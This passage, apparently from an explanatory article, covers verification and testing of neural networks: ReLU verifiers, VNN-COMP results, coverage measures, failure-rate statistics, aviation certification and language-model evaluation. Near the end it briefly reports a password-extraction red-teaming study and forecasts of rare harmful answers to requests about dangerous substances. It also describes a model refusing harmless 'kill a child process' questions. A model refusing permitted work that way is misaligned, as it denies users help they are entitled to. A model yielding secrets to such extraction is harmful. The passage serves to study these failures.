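The calculated lower bound is negative, so the proof fails, even though *y* never falls below 0.1. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at *x* = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which occurs at *x* = 0.85. In a network with many layers, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the previous layer and usually loosens them further.

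The verifier can restore precision by treating the second neuron's two states as separate cases. The first neuron needs no split because it is on throughout the region.

- With the second neuron off, *x* is between 0.6 and 0.7 and *y* = *x* − 0.3, which is at least 0.3.
- With it on, *x* is between 0.7 and 0.85 and *y* = 1.8 − 2*x*, which is at least 0.1.

Both minimums are positive, so the proof succeeds. In each case, *y* is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so standard methods for linear problems can find its minimum quickly, even with 784 inputs.

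Each additional neuron that a verifier has to split can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a worst case of 2^*n* subproblems for *n* ReLUs. For 256 neurons, that is 2^256, the maximum number of activation patterns. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because many neurons cannot switch within a small region and a verifier can stop working on a case as soon as its bounds settle the question.

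Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. Many current tools enclose each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For *x* from 0.6 to 0.85, h₂ is at most 0.6(*x* − 0.6), so *y* is at least 0.78 − 0.8*x*. This is never below 0.1 in that range, so the proof works without a split. These bounds can still be loose: for *x* from 0.25 to 0.75, where both neurons can switch, the best lower bound of this type is −0.015, although *y* never falls below 0.

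Calculating the tightest possible bounds everywhere would take too much computation. *Clip and Verify*, by the α,β-CROWN Team, estimates that a small image network with about 76,000 weights and biases would require solving 152,000 optimisation problems for every case. The team instead reuses information from earlier splits to tighten bounds with little computation.

A verifier that can keep splitting is "complete" if it always reaches an answer given enough time, so its practical use depends on how much time it needs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, PyRAT, which is complete for ReLU networks.

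### Why the general question is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right hint. NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

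*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether a region contains an input that breaks the property is in NP. A list of which ReLUs are on can serve as the certificate, because only a linear problem remains once they are known.

One can show that verifying a neural network is among the hardest problems in NP by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that needs only one hidden layer.

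1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Each condition becomes a neuron. For "*a* or *b* or not *c*", the neuron computes ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for true/false inputs it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.
4. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5), which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, so it is 0 only if every input is exactly true or false.

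The 3-SAT puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive.

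*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, proving that a single output never exceeds a threshold is coNP-hard. This is the counterpart of NP-hard for proving that no bad input exists. The result holds for any input region with nonzero volume, however small, so choosing a smaller *ε* does not remove the worst-case hardness.

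Other types of network can be even harder to verify. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks whose numbers are rounded to a few bits, when the property is stated in terms of those bits. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much harder problems. For some networks that process graphs, verification is undecidable, meaning no program can decide every case, however long it runs.

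All these results concern the hardest instances, and a particular network may be easy to verify. For example, the 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them within the time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit of between 20 seconds and about 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 of these cases and found counterexamples, which show that the network violates the property, in the other 1,182.

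The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 sets of cases.

| Task | Weights and biases | Time limit per case | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Digits (MNIST), house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Slanted MNIST digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | 5 minutes | 64 | 8 | 0 |
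| CIFAR-10 photographs, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The networks in the second row have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The published shares combine the three kinds of image, so they do not give a success rate for MNIST alone. Most of the solved cases are counterexamples, so the answers of many of these networks change within the region.

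The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The vision transformers were the smallest image networks in the table but had the largest share of unsolved cases, partly because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but the regions in its 18 cases vary greatly, and some allow a change to only a single pixel.

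The shares also depend on how contributors chose the cases. For the photographs in 100 classes, they left out images that simple bounds could verify. Kaulen's experiment gives a fairer picture because it used every test image. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks that had been trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of all the images and on 14% for the worst network.

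But making networks easier to verify also made them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved its answer for 66.0% when each pixel could change by two levels. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, indicates how much splitting contributes. It searched for counterexamples and tried to prove the rest with straight-line bounds, without splitting cases. It found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 compared with 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 compared with 1,982). Splitting does not explain the whole difference, because α,β-CROWN also uses other refinements and ran on a graphics processor.

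### Whether to trust the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT did so 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors and solved 3,108 cases. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The organisers can refute a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample, but the contributors had removed the images for which a standard attack could find one, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. The organisers hope eventually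 to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat calculations as exact, but computers round the results. In 2025, VNN-COMP's organisers found inputs that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. For 2026, they standardised the software used to check counterexamples. That makes the competition repeatable, but an input very close to the decision boundary may still get different answers on different machines.

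### The space between test images

Suppose a verifier proves that the digit reader's answer stays the same when each pixel of any of the 10,000 MNIST test images changes by at most *ε*. These proofs rule out adversarial changes of that size to those images, which no amount of random testing could do. They provide almost no information about how the digit reader will handle the next envelope at the post office. A newly written 5 is inside a proven region only if all 784 of its pixels are within *ε* of the corresponding pixels in a single test image. Moving a stroke sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels nearly white, a change of more than 200 brightness levels.

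A larger *ε* would not solve this, because the regions would include images of other digits, like the ones Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand, long before they joined up. The proof would then guarantee wrong answers. The right region for a 5 would contain exactly the images that people read as a 5, but nobody has a formula for it.

The slanted digits in the table are an attempt at a more natural region of inputs. The setup joins a digit classifier to a generative model that slants an image, and the verifier checks every image the generative model can produce within a range of settings. Slanting is closer to the variation in real handwriting than independent pixel changes are, but the proof covers only this one kind of distortion, and only as the generative model produces it.

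### Collision avoidance

Verification works better when the network is small and engineers can write the rules it should follow as inequalities. Katz and colleagues used prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn.

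One rule requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. Another forbids that advice when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such a rule defines both the inputs to check and the correct outputs for them, so the verifier needs no labelled examples.

Having only five inputs also helps, because a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. In the two-neuron example, the simple bounds failed for *x* from 0.6 to 0.85. They succeed if the verifier cuts that range at 0.725 and 0.7875 and bounds each of the three pieces separately. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, while halving each of 784 pixels gives about 10^236.

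When Katz and colleagues published their method, earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The first checks of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 checks within the 116-second limit for each. The networks passed 139 and failed 47. Each failure comes with a specific situation in which a network breaks a rule, which engineers can examine like any failed test.

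When a proof shows that the network obeys a rule, it can replace testing the network for that rule. A grid with 100 values for each of the five inputs would take 10 billion tests and still miss the points in between, whereas the proof covers every point in the region. But the ten ACAS Xu rules apply to only part of the input range, and outside that part the network could give a bad advisory without breaking any of them.

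Another set of cases in the 2026 competition, *cersyve*, does cover an entire bounded input range. It concerns simple control tasks described by two to six numbers. For each task, a network marks which states are safe, and the verifier checks whether any marked state violates the safety limits or leads to an unmarked state. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The calculation includes a model of how the controlled system moves, so a proof applies to the real machine only if that model is accurate enough.

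## What can testers measure in place of code coverage?

Few tasks have rules as precise as those for collision avoidance. For a digit reader, testers still have to choose images and judge whether they have enough. They can measure the activity of neurons inside the network, or count how many kinds of input their tests include. They can also draw tests from the network's expected use and calculate how often it is likely to fail.

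### Covering combinations of factors

Combinatorial coverage comes from testing ordinary software with many settings. The tester lists the factors that can vary, gives each a limited set of values and picks a number *t*. The coverage is then

combinations of *t* values that occur in the tests / combinations of *t* values that are possible.

With *t* = 2, full coverage means every value of each factor has occurred together with every value of every other factor. For example, a tester might describe a handwritten digit by three factors with two values each.

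| Test | Slant | Stroke | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | thin | small |
| 2 | left | thick | large |
| 3 | right | thin | large |
| 4 | right | thick | small |

These four tests cover all 12 pairs of values, while testing every combination of the three factors would take eight. With ten two-valued factors, six tests can cover every pair, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

Covering pairs is a reasonable goal if a fault usually depends on only a few factors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a limited number of interactions between components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software. A neural network's answer can depend on hundreds of pixels at once, so the tester has to find factors such that a fault usually depends on only a few of them.

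### Thirteen images that cover every pair of pixels

Pixels are a bad choice of factors for an image because just thirteen images can cover every pair of pixel values. If each of the 784 pixels can be black or white, there are about 1.2 million pairs to cover. The first image is completely black. Each pixel is white in exactly seven of the other twelve, and no two pixels are white in the same seven. There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of twelve, which is enough to give each of the 784 pixels a different set.

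Any two pixels then show all four combinations:

- Both are black in the first image.
- Both are white in at least two images, because seven and seven make fourteen and there are only twelve images to share.
- Each is white in some image where the other is black, because their two sets of seven differ but are equally large.

Twelve images would be too few, because 12 tests can cover at most 462 two-valued factors in pairs, while 13 can cover 792. In 1973 Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved that the maximum for *N* tests is the number of ways to choose *N*/2 (rounded up) items from *N* − 1.

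None of the thirteen images needs to look like a digit. One is blank. The others are 58% white on average, and they look like static if the tester assigns the sets of seven at random. These images have no correct label, so testers cannot use them to check whether the network reads digits correctly. The 70,000 real digits in MNIST do not reach full coverage, because the corner pixels are black in all of them.

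Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl say in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing combinations of the pixels in a 256-by-256 image is infeasible. That is true for combinations of all the pixels, but 20 black-and-white images would be enough to cover all four combinations of black and white for every pair of pixels. Their more serious objection is that coverage of single pixels is too fine-grained to mean anything.

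### Factors with a meaning

Cody and colleagues therefore described MNIST digits by four factors:

- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit has a closed loop, which they assumed for every 0, 6, 8 and 9
- the average brightness, in four groups
- the image's position on a map with 25 regions

The map comes from an autoencoder trained on upright digits. The autoencoder's compressed version of each image was reduced to two numbers, and the resulting square was divided into a 5-by-5 grid. Each image contains six pairs of values, such as "a 6 in region 14".

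They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. The network read 99% of upright test digits correctly. In the table, "new pairs" is the share of pairs in the rotated digits that never occur in the upright ones, and "lost pairs" is the share of pairs in the upright digits that never occur in the rotated ones. The last two columns divide the rotated digits into those without a new pair and those with at least one.

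| Rotation | New pairs | Lost pairs | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy without a new pair | Accuracy with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 4% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 6% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 9% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 15% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 25% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 28% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with errors, but the correlation is with the lost pairs. A tester would worry more about new pairs, which show that the input contains something absent from the training data, yet the share of new pairs hardly changes while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. Lost pairs and errors both increase with the angle, so results from six angles are weak evidence that lost pairs would predict errors under a different kind of change.

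The last two columns are better evidence. At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair, so the combination matters here, not just the position on the map. When Cody and colleagues instead set apart every image from a region that contained a new pair, most of the difference disappeared, and at 75° and 90° it reversed slightly.

But two of the four factors, the digit and the loop, come from the image's label. To find that an image is "a 6 in a region without upright 6s", the tester must already know that it is a 6, and can then check whether the network answers 6. The method is more useful for comparing two labelled datasets before anyone has chosen a network, or for a buyer who cannot look inside the network, a case Cody and colleagues have in mind.

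Their experiment on training data is harder to interpret. They compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15° with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On digits at 30°, 45° and 60°, the first network was right about 73% of the time and the second about 85%. The second network's training set left far fewer test images with a new pair (232 of 30,000, compared with 1,337), but it was also larger and included 30°, one of the test angles. Some of the 30° test images were apparently in that training set too.

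Retraining a network only on images with new pairs did not improve its results on rotated digits, and adding those images to a random sample made the results worse. Choosing images from the same regions of the map, whether or not they had a new pair, did improve the results.

The choice of factors determines what the measure can detect. Rotation barely changes a digit's brightness or its loop, and without the map Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors. They present their results as a rebuttal of *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, the 2019 paper that found adversarial examples spread throughout the cells of neuron-based measures. But their factors describe images, so the results do not answer that paper's criticism of measures that count neurons.

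### Factors that a network learns

A person has to think of factors like slant and thickness, and has to measure them in every image. A generative model can supply factors automatically. Byun and colleagues use the numbers in a variational autoencoder's compressed version of each image, which are called latent features. They divide the range of each feature into sections that hold equal numbers of training images and count the combinations of sections that the tests reach. For *d* features with *k* sections each, the coverage is

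combinations reached / *k*^*d*.

In a demonstration with two features, each divided into ten sections, 45 MNIST digits covered 34 of the 100 combinations. The team had deliberately left out every 2 and every 6, and some of the empty combinations were where those digits belong. The autoencoder can draw an image for an empty combination, so the tester can see what kind of digit is missing, which they couldn't tell from a neuron that no test has activated.

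Two features are too few to describe handwriting well, so the main experiments used seven. Dividing each feature into five sections gives 78,125 combinations, and 10,000 tests can reach at most 13% of them. Six sections give 279,936 combinations, and the same number of tests can reach less than 4%.

Byun and colleagues then selected up to 10,000 images from a larger pool, keeping an image only if it raised coverage. For the digit task, the pool contained more handwritten digits and some artificially corrupted ones. The table shows the share of tests that exposed an error, given for each task as a range across three networks.

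| How the tests were chosen | Digits | Steering a car |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.0–11.5% | 16.0–17.4% |
| Coverage of latent features, five sections | 7.1–7.7% | 30.9–50.0% |
| Coverage of latent features, six sections | 7.1–7.7% | 40.0–65.0% |
| Images the network was least certain about | 31.0–41.0% | 55.7–78.3% |

For steering, coverage of latent features exposed about two to four times as many errors as random choice, but for digits it exposed fewer than random choice. A suite stopped growing when no remaining image raised its coverage, which may have lowered some of the scores. Choosing the images with the least certain answers worked best for all the networks in the table, and it requires neither an autoencoder nor a coverage measure.

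A related measure, Input Distribution Coverage, also uses latent features but lets the tester choose how many to combine at a time. If the tester combines two at a time, seven features with five sections each give only 525 pairs of values to cover. Full coverage is therefore easier to reach, but the tests may miss faults that depend on three or more features. Both measures depend on the autoencoder's training images. If those images include no crossed 7s, no feature is likely to represent the bar, and the tester will not see that crossed 7s are missing.

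Such measures have been difficult to compare because each has its own software, if any. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs many of them through one interface. They include neuron coverage and its variants, surprise, Input Distribution Coverage, decision boundary coverage, and mutation scores, which are the share of deliberately damaged networks that a test suite can distinguish from the original. The tool stores intermediate results, such as the range of each neuron's outputs, so that testers do not have to recalculate them for every run.

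Kao and colleagues describe how the tool works but report no experiment comparing the measures, so their paper does not show which one finds the most faults. The tool makes that experiment easier to run, but only for networks built with the Keras library.

### Estimating the failure rate from a sample

Choosing images that the network is uncertain about is a good way to find errors, but the error rate on those images overstates how often the network fails. In the experiment by Byun and colleagues, digit-reading networks got 31% to 41% of the chosen images wrong, compared with about 11% of random images. To estimate the failure rate in use, testers need a random sample of the inputs that the network will receive.

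Suppose the network fails on a share *p* of those inputs. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If all *n* tests do pass, the tester can rule out any *p* so large that such a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

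*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a network passes *n* tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that a network with a higher rate would pass all the tests less than one time in twenty.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
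| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels or neurons, so ten thousand tests without a failure support the same claim for a digit reader as for the ticket function. But the number of tests needed rises in proportion to the reliability the tester wants to show. A person labelling one image per second without a break would take 95 years to label three billion images.

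A network rarely passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If it gets 51 of 10,000 images wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 0.4% to 0.7%. Wrong labels also limit what the tester can claim. At least 15 of the 10,000 MNIST test images have wrong or disputed labels, which is five times the limit of 3 in 10,000. A network that read every digit correctly would fail some of those tests, because passing them all would require repeating the labellers' mistakes.

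The tests must also be independent. If 100 people each write 100 digits, the 10,000 images provide less evidence than 10,000 independent tests would, because a network that can read one of a person's 7s can probably read the others. In the worst case, the images count as only 100 tests, and a run with no errors supports an upper limit of 3% on the error rate instead of 0.03%.

Developers also cannot reuse the tests freely. If they retrain the network on the images it failed and then test it on the same images, passing shows little about how it will handle new ones. Retraining also produces a different network, so the old results do not apply to it. Developers should draw a new sample each time, which makes labeling the main expense.

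### When the mix of inputs changes

An operational profile describes the inputs a network is expected to receive and how often each occurs. The failure rate applies to a particular network under a particular profile. The table shows a hypothetical digit reader at two post offices, in countries where people write the digit 7 differently.

| Kind of digit | Error rate | Share at the first office | Share at the second office |
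|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 95% | 87% |
| Faint | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Crossed 7 | 20% | 1% | 9% |
| All digits | | 0.57% errors | 2.14% errors |

The same network makes nearly four times as many errors at the second office. A tester who knows the error rate for each kind of digit can calculate the overall error rate there from each kind's share of the digits, without labelling more images. This works only if the second office receives no new kinds of digit and each kind is as hard to read as at the first office.

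Actual shifts can be larger. The three models that Byun and colleagues trained to read digits were 98.9% to 99.4% accurate on images set aside from their own dataset, but only 90.2% to 91.8% accurate on the pool of additional and corrupted digits. A tester who used the first result to predict performance on the pool would have expected about a tenth of the actual errors.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness. At the first office, the network is right on more than 99% of all digits but misreads one crossed 7 in five. To show that a network misreads no more than 1% of crossed 7s, a tester would need it to read 300 of them without an error. A random sample would need about 30,000 images to include that many. Collecting crossed 7s separately takes less work, but the tester first needs a list of the kinds of digit that matter, which input coverage is meant to provide.

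### Fewer labels for the same precision

Labelling images is often much harder than collecting them. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to test a network on scans of its own patients. Scanning volunteers is fairly easy, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may take a biopsy.

Testers can use fewer labels if they group the unlabelled images by the network's confidence and sample from each group. Suppose the network has high confidence on 90% of the images and gets 0.1% of those wrong, and has low confidence on the other 10% and gets 20% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 2.09%. An estimate from 1,000 random images would typically be off by about 0.45 percentage points. If testers instead label 500 images from each group and weight the two results by 90% and 10%, the typical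 error falls to 0.22 points. A simple random sample would need about 4,200 labels to be as precise.

The saving depends on how well the network's confidence predicts its errors. If both groups had an error rate of 2.09%, the same division would take about 1.6 times as many labels as random sampling. Li and colleagues found that the method works very well when the network suits the data, but that its performance drops drastically when the network fits the data poorly, which is the problem that testing on local data is supposed to reveal.

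They therefore use the outputs of the last hidden layer, which tend to remain informative when the final answers do not. Their program divides the range of each neuron's outputs into sections, much as *k*-multisection coverage does. It then picks a small set of images whose outputs fall into each section about as often as those of the whole unlabelled collection. In experiments with three types of network, the method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision.

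The method uses neuron outputs differently from the coverage measures. *K*-multisection coverage counts a rare output as much as a common one, so a suite that maximises it over-represents unusual images. Li and colleagues try to keep rare outputs rare because they want to estimate how often the network is right. They similarly interpret coverage of ordinary code as a way to avoid duplicate tests.

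Halving the number of labels is valuable when each one requires a biopsy, but it hardly changes what testers can show about very rare failures. Even if the same saving applied to the rule of three, testers would still need 1.5 billion tests to put an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation already has rules on code coverage, so its regulators have had to decide how to treat neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give a neural network 100% structural coverage. The existing software standards still apply to the code that runs the network, but developers need other evidence that the network has learned the right behaviour.

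The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for this. In an overview for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operational domain, the aviation counterpart of a validity domain. The evidence should include representative data, correct labels and robustness tests. EASA also advises authorities to ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

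Bezzecchi and colleagues list more specific objectives from EASA's guidance. Developers must measure performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and they must quantify how well the network generalises to new inputs. These requirements combine both substitutes for code coverage, because the data must cover the domain and developers must use a separate sample to measure how well the network performs there.

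Much of this was still in draft in 2026. EASA published proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. On 3 June 2026 it proposed a third version of its technical guidance, with a ten-week consultation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second rule proposal for 2026.

The standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, which they call ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. Their committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development.

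The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. It also excludes software at levels A and B, where a failure would have the most severe consequences. At level C, the highest it allows, the ordinary rules require only statement coverage, which one image can achieve for the digit reader. The draft therefore does not yet need a substitute for decision coverage or MC/DC.

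EASA's overview, the committee's presentation and the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues all focus on data, performance and robustness. None of them lists neuron coverage as acceptable evidence, but they are summaries and do not rule out a developer submitting it as supporting evidence.

The FAA has proceeded case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins had to document the network's design and operating conditions, its training data, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply the right answer for any test input. Labeling the inputs would then take only computing time, so testing on millions of them would be practical. The function is also low-risk (level D),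 because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements existing standards on faulty electronics and on systems that work as designed but not well enough to be safe. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard.

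## Do the same limits apply to language models?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that continues a text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, a program picks a token based on these scores, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Several of the limits seen with the digit reader also apply to language models. The network does largely the same arithmetic whatever the prompt's wording, so code coverage is just as uninformative. Ren and colleagues found that neuron coverage is little help in finding errors. By the rule of three, showing that failures are very rare still takes a huge number of random prompts. But prompts are harder to vary gradually than images, and answers do not come from a fixed list of classes.

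### Counting prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of 100 tokens. That is fewer than the 10^1888 images the digit reader can receive, but many prompts are longer, and there are more possible prompts of 378 tokens than images. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, just as nearly all possible images look like static.

A tester can change an image very slightly by making one pixel one level brighter, but the smallest change to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token, and a single added "not" can reverse the meaning. A 100-token prompt has about 10 million neighbours that differ in one token and about 50 trillion that differ in two. Bisection can turn one prompt into another token by token and find a replacement that changes the answer, but it cannot narrow the change further because nothing lies halfway between two tokens.

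Gradients are also less useful for language models. A program can use them to calculate how to adjust the list of numbers that represents each token, but the adjusted list usually doesn't match any token. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore uses gradients only to guess which replacement tokens would make a chosen output more likely. One of its methods treats each token's effect separately, while another replaces one token at a time and takes the whole prompt into account. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

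### A boundary that depends on a judge

If a program always picks the highest-scoring token, a language model has decision boundaries between next tokens, like the digit reader's boundaries between digits. But users care about whole answers, and two helpful answers may share few words. A boundary between "helps" and "declines" exists only once a judge sorts the answers into those classes. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another language model. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs and checking whether the reply ends with "YES".

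A poor judge puts the boundary in the wrong place. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, told models to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. Their risk score was based on the probability that the answer's first token was the password. When they sampled 8,064 longer answers from a model with 4 billion weights, 388 revealed the password, but a judge that read only the first token would have missed 170 of these (44%) because the password appeared later.

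### One request in five wordings

Programs that run language models usually pick tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores, so a model may help with a request once and refuse it the next time. Each prompt therefore has a probability of producing each kind of answer, rather than a fixed place on one side of a decision boundary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability.

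Suppose somebody wants to close a program that has stopped responding. The figures below are invented.

| Wording | Refusals per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| How do I close a frozen program? | 0 |
| How do I end a frozen process? | 0 |
| How do I kill a frozen process? | 1 |
| How do I kill a child process? | 8 |
| How do I kill a child without leaving a zombie? | 40 |

In computing, a child is a process that another process started, and a zombie is a finished process that the system still lists. All five questions are therefore harmless, and every refusal is a fault. A tester who asks each question once has a 55% chance of seeing no refusals. If the tester sets the boundary at a 50% refusal rate, none of the questions crosses it, even though the model refuses the last one for two users in five.

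Repeated sampling reveals such differences, but it takes many samples when the unwanted answer is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt with fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give each answer. The estimates can show how sensitive a model is to changes in its input.

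### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test set may contain a thousand prompts, while a widely used model receives billions a day. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, use a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure for any single prompt in a large set. Their method can work even if the model never fails on the sample.

For each prompt in the sample, they measure the elicitation probability *p* and convert it into a score,

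*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer prompts. In this invented example, a tester measures the first two rows from 1,000 prompts and forecasts the others.

| One prompt in ... | Score *ψ* | Probability *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|
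| 100 | −2.08 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | −1.39 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | −0.69 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% |

The score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. No prompt in the sample is likely to cause a failure on a single try, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure more than a third of the time.

Many small probabilities also add up. If prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

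1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

For 10,000 prompts with a probability of one in 10,000 each, that is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which does not require sampling answers. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

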